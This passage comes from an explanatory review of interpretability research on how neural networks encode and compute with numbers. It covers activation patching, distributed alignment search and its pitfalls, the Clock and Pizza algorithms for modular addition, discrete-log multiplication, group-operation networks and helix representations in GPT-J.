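where a is the original activation, a + δ is the one from the other run, and M is a score computed from the output, such as how strongly the model prefers one answer to another.

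If a model is working on 37 + 8 and a researcher replaces the activation at "37" with the one at "52" from 52 + 8, the answer should change from 45 to 60. This result alone would give little evidence about the encoding, because the patch copies all the information about 52, and the answer would be 60 whether the model used a line, a circle or a memorised table. To test for a circle, the researcher has to replace only the part of the activation that lies in the circle's plane. For a circle of period 10, this patch should change the last digit and keep the tens digit, so that 37 becomes 32 and the answer becomes 40.

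The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer and the token. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, steered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on calendar problems. Steering at the month or interval tokens affected the answer mainly in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In the last third, steering at the final token had the main effect. An intervention on the right encoding can therefore fail because the model has already moved the information elsewhere.

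Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a way to find the subspace to patch. The researcher first proposes an algorithm with named variables, such as the first and second numbers in a sum. DAS then looks for a rotation of the activations after which each variable has its own coordinates. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write the patch as

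ĥ = W⁻¹[(I − D)W·h(target) + D·W·h(source)]

W is the rotation, and I is the identity matrix. The matrix D keeps the coordinates of the chosen variable and sets the others to zero. The formula rotates both activations, takes the chosen variable from the source and everything else from the target, and rotates the result back.

Suppose, for example, that a model's activation at the equals sign has only two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, and that the model stores the first number of a sum as 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ and the second as −0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂.

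| | Activation (h₁, h₂) | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: 3 + 2 | (0.2, 3.6) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Source: 4 + 1 | (1.6, 3.8) | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Target after the patch | (0.8, 4.4) | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Both prompts have the answer 5, but after the patch the model should answer 6. The patch changes both h₁ and h₂ because each number is stored across both coordinates. Copying only h₁ from the source would give (1.6, 3.6), which the model would decode as about 3.84 and 0.88. This would corrupt the second number without correctly replacing the first.

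Nobody knows the rotation for a real model in advance, so DAS starts with an arbitrary one. It makes many patches and adjusts the rotation, but not the model's weights, until the model gives the answers that the algorithm predicts. The researcher then patches new pairs of prompts. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these patches after which the model gives the predicted answer.

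The rotation is sometimes needed to find an encoding. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs true if both pairs match or both differ, and false otherwise. A natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers found no set of neurons that stored the result for one pair, but after rotating the activations they found a subspace that did.

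A high IIA shows that a subspace acts like the proposed variable, but not what shape the values form there. A circle, a line and a scatter of unrelated points could all produce a high IIA if each value had its own position. To connect the result to a geometric encoding, a researcher has to look at the points in the subspace and test values in between.

### Straight and curved paths

Many steering experiments move an activation along a straight line by adding a fraction of the difference between the average activations for two values. If the model represents the values along a curve, the intermediate points on that line can be far from any activation the model normally produces.

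On a circle of radius 1 and period 10, for example, 0 and 4 are 144 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them has the correct angle for 2, but is only 0.31 from the centre. The midpoint between 0 and 5 is the centre, which has no angle. Moving along the circle instead keeps the distance from the centre at 1 and the angle defined.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the probabilities the model assigned to the next number closely followed the same bell curve. The model's activations for distributions with means from 300 to 700 lay along a curved line.

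The team then tried to move the model from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 by going halfway towards 700. Moving along the straight line brought the mean to 500 but made the predicted distribution much wider than it should have been. When they followed the fitted curve instead, the mean also reached 500, and the width stayed close to its original value. The curve therefore matters to the output in this case, since leaving it changed the width, which the researchers had meant to hold constant.

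Probes in the same study had a similar limit. A probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 worked progressively worse on pairs further along the curve. A single direction can fit a short piece of a curve well without fitting the whole curve.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) also found that curved steering worked better than straight steering for traits such as power-seeking in two small language models. In artificial data on curved surfaces, its advantage grew with the curvature. This test measures only how close the steered points stay to the data, so it helps explain why straight steering can fail but doesn't show how a language model uses the surface.

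Some straight steps cause no problem. When Gurnee and colleagues substituted one character count for another, they moved the activation from one point on the curve to another, so it doesn't matter that the straight line between the points leaves the curve.

### Can a patch create a mechanism that the model never uses?

Patched activations can leave the normal range even without partial steps. Suppose numbers lie on a circle of period 4, with 0 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from 0 and the second from 1 gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that patching single coordinates eventually produces such points for almost any shape. They also measured patched activations from three common methods, including a version of DAS, and found that all three differed from natural ones.

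The danger is that an unnatural activation may produce the predicted answer by an unnatural route. Grant and colleagues construct a small network to show this. Its activations have four coordinates, and it assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. One of these units computes

h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

and is active only if the result is above zero. The network has four natural inputs, two in each class, and this unit is silent for all of them. For (1, 0, 1, 0), which belongs to class A, it computes 0, and another unit identifies the class. For (0, 0, 1, 0), which belongs to class B, it computes −1.

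A standard patch adds the difference between the averages of the two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B input, which becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit then computes 0.5, and the network switches to class A as the researcher predicted. But the switch happens only through this unit, which is never active for a natural input. The experiment appears to confirm an account of how the network recognises class A, even though the network has used a different route.

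Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, and the patch adds an unnatural vector v for which Wv = 0, the layer's output doesn't change. Whether a departure matters also depends on the claim, since an unnatural activation that leaves the final answer unchanged can still mislead someone who wants to know what a particular neuron does. A patch that seems harmless in one context can also change the answer in another.

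Grant and colleagues partly addressed this problem by adding a second goal to DAS, which was to keep each patched activation close to the average of natural activations with the same values while still producing the predicted answer. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this goal a small weight brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering the IIA. In artificial data, training on closeness alone reduced the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, with an IIA above 99% in both cases. The resulting rotation also worked better on classes outside its training data.

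This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because even a small departure can activate a silent unit. For circles and other curves, a simple precaution is to patch the whole plane at once with values from real prompts and check that the result lies among natural activations.

### Can a flexible mapping fit any algorithm?

DAS normally allows only a rotation, or a similar linear map, between the activations and the variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, under certain conditions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm for the same task with perfect IIA.

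There are five conditions: the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can; different inputs always produce different activations; for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it; the network is large enough to match the algorithm's steps in order; and the network solves the task correctly. Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models come close to meeting these conditions.

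The activations still contain the whole input, so a sufficiently powerful map can recover the input, work out the algorithm's variables by itself, and then choose an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The researcher then credits the network with a calculation that the map did.

Experiments have also produced such maps. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on this task. A flexible map reached an IIA of 100% in models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In a smaller network for the matching-pairs task, a flexible map reached over 80% before any training.

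One reply is to use only simple maps. In the largest Pythia model, a flexible map gave nearly perfect results at every stage of training, while the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability. This suggests that linear maps reveal more about the model. But Sutter and colleagues couldn't turn this observation into a formal argument, and even linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy on the task.

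Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps one allows. They argue that the choice should depend on the explanation's purpose, and that generalisation and prediction are the best guides. A result by Sutter and colleagues supports this view. The flexible map's IIA was low on test sentences that contained only names absent from the training sentences, because the map had learned something about particular names rather than about the algorithm.

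The objection is less serious for circles. A circle is curved, but it lies in a flat plane, and a rotation is enough to separate that plane from the rest of the activation, so researchers can study circles and helices with linear maps. They should still run the same search on a model with random weights and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) there, because if the method also succeeds on an untrained model, its success can't be evidence of what training produced.

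### Finding the parts that do the calculation

Even a well-controlled patch shows only that the model responds correctly to a value. To show that the model uses the encoding's geometry, a researcher needs to find the attention heads or neurons that act on the encoding and show from their weights or outputs what they do to it. The clearest case so far is the boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which rotate the curve for the character count relative to the curve for the line width. This rotation would be unnecessary if the model treated the counts as separate labels.

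The search for these components is expensive, since a large model has thousands of heads and far more neurons, and patching tests them one at a time. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the output score:

estimated Δ = ∇M · δ

where ∇M is the slope of the score with respect to the activation. The estimate is exact if the score changes in a straight line. But suppose the score is the square of the activation, and the patch changes the activation from 0 to 3. The true effect is 9, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero too, and the researcher would discard an important component.

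Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and very little from the component itself. They add a second-order term that removes the error in the example. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that divides the patch into five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. Their procedure estimates every effect with little compute and flags doubtful estimates for correction. A real patch is still better evidence than an estimate for a claim about a particular head.

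An explanation that names specific components is usually incomplete. Other heads may perform part of the same computation, and finding a head that rotates a circular representation doesn't show how much of the final answer depends on it. Ablating or patching that head alone gives an estimate. The head can also contribute less on ordinary prompts than on prompts the researcher chose because they showed the effect clearly.

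### Predicting mistakes

An account of a model's method should also explain when the model goes wrong. Geiger and colleagues use three criteria for saying that part of a system represents something: it carries information about the thing, the system uses that information, and it can be wrong. Researchers can test the third criterion by examining a model's mistakes. Suppose a model answers 55 to 37 + 8. If its encoding of the sum caused the mistake, the encoding should be near 55 before the model writes the answer, and moving it to 45 should correct the answer. If the encoding was already at 45, the error came from a later step.

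Researchers can always describe a network's algorithm in a way that includes its errors. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows a simple rule except on one input. Strictly, it implements a more complicated rule that includes the exception. They suggest that the simple rule may still explain more, partly because simple rules tend to give better predictions. Since almost any account can be adjusted to fit known errors, researchers have reason to state their prediction before looking at the errors.

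A prediction is most useful when it would be false under rival explanations. The effect of "@@" on Haiku's line breaks doesn't show whether the model uses a curve or a straight line. GPT-J's errors of exactly ten are hard to explain with a line, but they could also come from separate codes for each digit. A sharper test would be to shift the angle on one circle by a known amount and check whether the model gives the predicted wrong answer. On GPT-J's circle of period 10, a shift of 36 degrees should change the last digit by one, which there is no reason to expect if each digit has a separate code.

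## What encodings do small transformers learn for one algebraic operation?

Small transformers trained from scratch on a single operation, such as addition modulo 113, often represent the numbers as points on circles and use those points to calculate. Researchers can trace the whole calculation because the model has only a layer or two and can be run on every possible input. These models also see no ordinary text. Each number is a token with a random starting vector, and the model can learn only from the correct answers, so any circles must come from the operation rather than from how often people write round numbers.

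### Adding on a clock face

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known example, a one-layer transformer trained on prompts of the form "a b =", where the answer is a + b modulo 113. The model had four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but failed on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump from memorising to generalising is called grokking.

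The method the model ends up with is now known as the Clock algorithm. It uses several circles, each with a frequency k, which is the number of full turns the circle makes as n goes from 0 to 112. In the terms used earlier, the period is 113/k. With w = 2πk/113, the model proceeds as follows:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and MLP neurons combine these into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), using the addition formulas of school trigonometry.
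3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), added up over all the frequencies.

The third step needs only a weighted sum, because

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

and cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each candidate. The score is highest when c is the right answer, since every cosine is then 1.

Nanda and colleagues' main model used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the scores for three candidates, with each frequency weighted equally.

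| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| One too high | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| Eight too high | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

On the circle with frequency 14, the right answer and an answer eight too high are almost at the same point, because 14 × 8 is 112, just short of a full turn. They are only slightly farther apart on the circle with frequency 42, but well separated on those with frequencies 35 and 52.

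Nanda and colleagues supported this account with most of the kinds of evidence listed in the previous section. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeable in the embedding, and the later layers used five of them. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, accounted for almost all of the weights from the neurons to the scores. Along each of these directions, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' output. In ablation tests, removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the predictions clearly worse. Removing everything except those five cut the model's loss, a measure of its error, by 70%. When the ten directions were removed from the neurons' output, the model did worse than uniform guessing. These results located the trigonometric step in this model, which nobody has done in GPT-J.

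Once they knew the algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. The model memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. The circles formed over the next 8,000 passes, while accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. That accuracy rose only afterwards, as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed what the model had memorised. So a model can contain most of a general method while still getting new problems wrong.

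### Adding by averaging

A model that represents numbers as points on a circle can calculate with them in more than one way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found a second method, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

On a clock face, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 1 and 3, which are at 30 and 90 degrees, find the direction of their midpoint, 60 degrees, and double it to get 120 degrees, or 4 o'clock. The sum 10 + 6 is also 4 on a clock. Its midpoint is in the direction of 240 degrees, and doubling that gives 480 degrees, or 120 after subtracting a full turn. The two midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre but on the same line through it. Each answer has its own line, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza.

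In symbols, the midpoint of the points for a and b is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

A network can double the angle using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. This is convenient because two neurons that set negative values to zero can together compute an absolute value. The Clock instead has to multiply two varying quantities, which is harder without attention.

The method is weak when a and b are far apart on the circle, because the first factor in the formula is then small. If a and b are on opposite sides, their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum is. On a clock face, for example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint but different sums. The modulus 59 is odd, so no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. A model using the Pizza algorithm should therefore give the correct answer a lower score for such inputs, while a model using the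 Clock algorithm should not.

Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a transformer with attention fixed to be uniform. After they isolated single circles in its embedding, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Accuracy rose from 32.8% of pairs with one circle to 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. A standard transformer didn't show the pattern. When the team varied the strength of attention between uniform and standard, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

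Only 34% of the accurate one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones met the team's strict criterion for circular embeddings. Some of the others had embeddings along a line or a more complicated curve, and the team didn't work out how these networks add.

### Are the Clock and the Pizza one algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of one more general method. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says that a number can be identified by its remainders after division by suitable smaller numbers. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A network could find each remainder separately and then choose the one answer that fits them all.

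This works exactly only if the modulus is not prime. With modulus 66, a neuron tuned to frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and so on. These numbers form a coset, a set whose members all have the same remainder when divided by 6. With modulus 67, which is prime, the same frequency repeats about every 6.09 numbers. The neuron then responds most strongly to 0, a little less to 6 and 61, and less again to 12 and 55. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to one of these sets, and several frequencies together identify the answer.

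They also proved how many frequencies this takes. If a network picks m frequencies at random, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, four frequencies are enough. For a modulus ten times as large, six are enough. In the networks they trained, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

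Neurons tuned to sine waves will respond to approximate cosets, so the claim that they do adds little information. The fit of sine waves to many different networks is stronger evidence. The team trained transformers and plain networks with one to four layers, and in most cases could replace the first-layer neurons with fitted sine waves without losing accuracy.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), members of the same team examined two models that Zhong and colleagues had published, one Clock and one Pizza. For each model, they plotted the inputs to all the neurons tuned to one frequency, for every pair of numbers. Both plots were flat discs, with two directions explaining more than 99% of the variance. Averaging produces a disc, while a pure Clock would produce a circle. They concluded that the pure Clock doesn't arise in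 practice.

This is compatible with the main finding of Nanda and colleagues, who measured the neurons' output rather than their input. The input can be a disc while the output is the angle of the sum. Zhong and colleagues' two models also still differ, since the scores of one depended much more on the distance between the inputs than those of the other. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the same algorithm and partly about which layer to judge it by.

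### Multiplication and the order of the numbers

Transformers learned multiplication modulo 113, but two studies from 2024 found that their solutions used all the frequencies instead of a few. Nguyen (2026) showed in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that the researchers got this result because they had listed the numbers in the wrong order.

The right order comes from exponents. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through every number from 1 to 6:

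| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Modulo 7, the powers of 3 include every number from 1 to 6, so 3 is called a generator. The exponent that produces a number is its discrete logarithm. Two numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Exponents wrap around at 6, not 7. For 4 × 5, the exponents are 4 and 5, which add up to 9 and wrap to 3, so the answer is 3³, which is 6.

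Multiplying numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents. A model that places numbers on a circle by their exponents can multiply by adding angles. But when the numbers are listed in the ordinary order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, their exponents are 0, 2, 1, 4, 5, 3, so a smooth wave over the exponents looks like noise.

Nguyen trained a transformer with the same design as Nanda and colleagues' on the products of the numbers 1 to 112, leaving out zero because it has no discrete logarithm. The model memorised the training pairs within about 500 passes and generalised between passes 9,000 and 14,000. Nguyen then searched the embedding and the neurons for waves, once with the numbers in their usual order and once with them ordered by their exponents, again using 3 as the generator.

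| Measure | Usual order | Order of exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's frequencies | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Effective number of frequencies | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Frequencies more than five times the median strength | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when one dominates. The four strong frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. Frequency 56 alternates between +1 and −1, so it encodes only whether the exponent is even or odd.

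With α, β and γ for the exponents of a, b and a candidate answer c, the proposed algorithm gives c the score

Σ A cos(2πk(α + β − γ)/112)

where the sum runs over the four frequencies and A is the strength of each. This is the Clock's score with exponents in place of numbers. When Nguyen rearranged the neurons' activations by exponent, many showed diagonal stripes, as they should if they depend on α + β.

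The operation fixes the order of the data before anyone looks at the model, except for the choice of generator, and a different generator only renumbers the frequencies without changing how many are strong. There is therefore little risk of being misled by reordering the data until a pattern appears, or of the problem described in the previous section, where a flexible enough mapping can find any algorithm in any network.

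The evidence is still structural. Nguyen reports no ablation or patching, so nobody has shown that the model fails without the four frequencies or that moving a number along its circle changes the product as predicted. It is also unclear whether the model adds the angles or averages the points, as in the Pizza algorithm. The pattern appeared for ten primes between 59 and 113, with four to seven strong frequencies each. For 113, it appeared in about 80% of runs with different random starting weights. The other 20% need an explanation if the mechanism is universal, as Nguyen claims.

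A flat spectrum means only that there are no simple waves in the order tested, so a search for circles in the order 1, 2, 3 would have missed this one.

### Operations where the order matters

Unlike in addition or multiplication, order can change the result when shuffling cards. Swapping the first two of the cards ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB. The 120 shuffles of five cards form a group called S5. A group is a set with one associative operation, an identity (leaving the cards alone) and an inverse for each element (undoing the shuffle). Researchers have trained networks to predict which single shuffle has the same effect as two in succession. Most of these networks have one hidden layer and no attention, so they are simpler than transformers.

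Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in 2023 that the networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices. A representation in the mathematical sense assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. Irreducible representations are those that can't be split into smaller ones, and they play the part that frequencies play in modular addition. In their account, the network scores a candidate c by

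tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

where ρ(a) is the matrix for a, c⁻¹ is the inverse of c, and tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and a rotation by an angle θ has the trace 2 cos θ. The score is then 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock's score again.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network but came to a different conclusion. They found that most neurons responded to cosets, such as all the shuffles that move a card from one particular place to another. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the simplest case, where the "matrix" is a single number that indicates whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps.

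One of their examples is a neuron that helps determine whether two shuffles together move the card in place 5 to place 1. This happens only if the first shuffle moves it to some place m and the second moves the card in place m to place 1. Each shuffle adds a value to the neuron's input:

| Place m | First shuffle moves the card from place 5 to m | Second shuffle moves the card from m to place 1 |
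|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

The two values add up to zero exactly when the places match, so a nonzero total means the card doesn't end up in place 1. The neuron sets negative totals to zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. With a set of such neurons for each of the 25 pairs of places, the network can identify any shuffle.

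Stander and colleagues tested this account's predictions on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's values should destroy the cancellation, and accuracy fell to 0%, while reversing both should make no difference, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing each neuron's activation function with an absolute value should reduce the loss, because negative totals would then count too, and it did. The matrix account does not predict this last result.

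The two accounts were hard to tell apart because they predict nearly the same scores. For the main four-dimensional representation of S5, the trace for a shuffle is the number of cards it leaves in place, minus one. Ranking candidates by how many cards they put in the same place as the true answer gives the same order. A correlation between the network's scores and the traces, which was one of the arguments for the matrix account, therefore can't show which account is right.

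Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a small set of vectors in the weights that both sides had missed. The matrices only rearrange these vectors. For S5 there are five, one for each card, evenly spaced in four dimensions. In a network trained on shuffles of four cards, the vectors were the corners of a tetrahedron. The matrices and the cosets therefore describe the same arrangement of vectors.

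To check their explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses it to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. A good explanation should make this calculation faster than testing every pair. For 45% of their S5 networks, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy and ran three times faster than testing every pair. The guarantee was weaker for the other 55%, so the explanation may be incomplete for those networks. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee.

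Predicting the encoding before training is a more demanding test, which Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) carry out in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*. They calculated from the table of S5 alone that the embeddings should settle in one of two 16-dimensional subspaces of the 120-dimensional space available. Ordinary networks took a median of 64,050 training steps to generalise. Networks confined to one of these subspaces took 150, while networks confined to a random subspace of the same size couldn't even learn their training examples.

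Jeong and colleagues also calculated the highest accuracy a network could reach without the subspaces. For example, a network that distinguishes only even shuffles from odd ones can be right at most once in 60 tries, because there are 60 of each. No network exceeded its limit across 17 groups and four operations. In another experiment, they paused training and rotated the embeddings towards the predicted subspace. The networks then generalised 2.4 times sooner, compared with only 1.1 times sooner after an equally large rotation towards a random subspace.

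Without intervention, the networks ended with a median of 90% of their embedding in the predicted subspace. Eight of the twenty had only 33% to 57% there and still answered perfectly. The subspace is clearly important, but a network can generalise even when much of its embedding lies outside it.

### Multiplying numbers with several digits

In all these tasks each element is a single token. When the numbers have several digits, the model also has to combine the right digits. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) studied products of two four-digit numbers. After ordinary training, a transformer with two layers and four heads per layer got about 1% of them right, and one with twelve layers did no better.

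The difficulty lies in the middle digits. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call those of the two factors a₀, a₁, ... and b₀, b₁, ... To find digit k of the product, a model needs the running sum

ĉ(k) = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from digit k − 1

The digit is the remainder of ĉ(k) after division by ten, and the new carry is the number of whole tens. For 12 × 34, the running sums are 2 × 4 = 8, 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, and 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which is 4. The digits from right to left are therefore 8, 0 and 4, giving 408. In a four-digit problem, digit 3 depends on ten of the sixteen products of single digits. Under ordinary training, the small model learned the first two digits (starting from the right) and the last, then digit 2, and never learned digits 3 to 6.

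The same small model reached 100% when the researchers trained it by implicit chain of thought. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. The training examples included this reasoning at first, but the researchers removed a few more tokens of it at each stage until only the problem and the answer were left. The model then had to carry out the missing steps in its activations.

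The model that succeeded uses earlier positions in the text as storage. At each position, a head in the first layer attends to one pair of digits and stores the information needed for their product there. When the model writes digit 2 of the answer, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, and to others needed for the carry. A linear probe recovered the running sum much more accurately from this model than from the one that had failed.

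The stored pairs have a regular geometry. A head that divides its attention between two digits outputs a weighted average of their vectors, so its possible outputs form a Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of a point from one shape and a point from another. A plot of them shows ten clusters, one for each value of the first digit, and each cluster is a small copy of the pattern the ten clusters form together. The average records which two digits are involved, but a later step still has to multiply them, although Bai and colleagues say that the heads form the partial products in this way.

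In the last layer, the digits lie on a pentagonal prism. One direction separates even digits from odd ones, and within each group the five digits form a pentagon. The even-odd direction is the Fourier feature with period 2, and the pentagons come from the features with period 5. Together with the features with period 10 and a constant, these explained a median of 84% of the variance in the embeddings and 99% in the last layer. Five waves fitted to ten unrelated values would explain about 56% on average, so the last-layer result is much more striking than the embedding result. The team didn't patch or ablate the prism, so its role in the calculation is unproven.

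They tested their explanation of the failure by training the model without any written steps but with an auxiliary loss, an extra training goal that required two second-layer heads to predict the running sum at each digit. The small model then reached 99% accuracy, so it had enough capacity, and ordinary training had failed to teach it to gather distant digits. This fix isn't general, because a researcher must already know which intermediate quantity to supply.

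### From small models to pretrained ones

Results from small models prove that ordinary training can produce a calculation with circles, but not that a pretrained language model performs one. Nanda and colleagues' model had circles with periods such as 113/14, or about 8.1, and the periods in models of this kind vary with the random starting weights. Pretrained models, by contrast, consistently have periods of 2, 5 and 10, which also appear in the statistics of their training text. A helix in a pretrained model could therefore have a different origin and use from a circle in a small one.

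The methods are also hard to transfer. Nanda and colleagues point out that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a model with a single task, whereas larger models contain many circuits for harder tasks. Stander and colleagues could check every possible input but still found it difficult to be confident about the mechanism. Jeong and colleagues' prediction requires each element of the group to enter the network as a separate, unprocessed symbol, so it doesn't apply to a language model, where other layers have processed the input before the calculation starts.

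Small models are more useful as a source of specific hypotheses. For example, if a pretrained model averaged points instead of adding angles, its output should be less certain when the two numbers are on opposite sides of its circles. A researcher could check this from the output scores alone. The hypotheses have a limited range, though, because every model in this section could store information about an element in that element's embedding, since the token always meant the same thing. In algebra, x can be 3 in one problem and 12 in the next, so a fixed position on a circle can't represent its value.

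## Do language models add and compare numbers by their geometry?

Language models seem to add numbers by representing them on circles, but compare them along a straight line. The evidence on addition comes mainly from GPT-J and Llama models, and researchers disagree about whether these models use one method or many narrow rules. The evidence on comparison comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Its activations for numbers form a curve, but changing them along a single direction is enough to control which of two numbers it picks as larger.

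### Building the helix of a sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama-3.1-8B answered 98.0% correctly, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. All three represent numbers on the helix described earlier, with its line and four circles.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers patched an idealised version of it into the model. Suppose the model is working on 52 + 8. The researchers replace the activation at "52" with the fitted helix's point for 37, which leaves out anything else the model represents about 37, and measure how much the score for 45 (37 + 8) rises. They did the same with the complete activation for 37 and with three other approximations: the circles without the line, a polynomial curve with no built-in periods, and the leading principal components. For addition and five other tasks, the table shows how much each approximation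 raised the right answer's score on average, at its best layer, as a share of the rise with the complete activation. The complete activation raised the score by between 5.5 and 8.3 on every task except *a* modulo 2, where the rise was only about 1.

| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
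| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a modulo 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the complete activation. It has a larger effect than the principal components, even though they capture more of the variance, so it seems to isolate the part of the activation that matters for the sum. The circles alone do almost as well, which suggests the line contributes little. In two controls, a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, and a helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still worked on the other 20%. Ablating the helix harmed addition about as much as ablating the whole activation.

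The helix works less well for division, multiplication by 1.5 and the small equation, where the principal components have a larger effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the activations may contain further structure that other tasks use. The equation is a very weak test of algebra because the model only has to copy the value of a.

They propose that GPT-J adds in four steps:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
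2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token, the equals sign.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few heads, turn this helix into scores for the possible answers.

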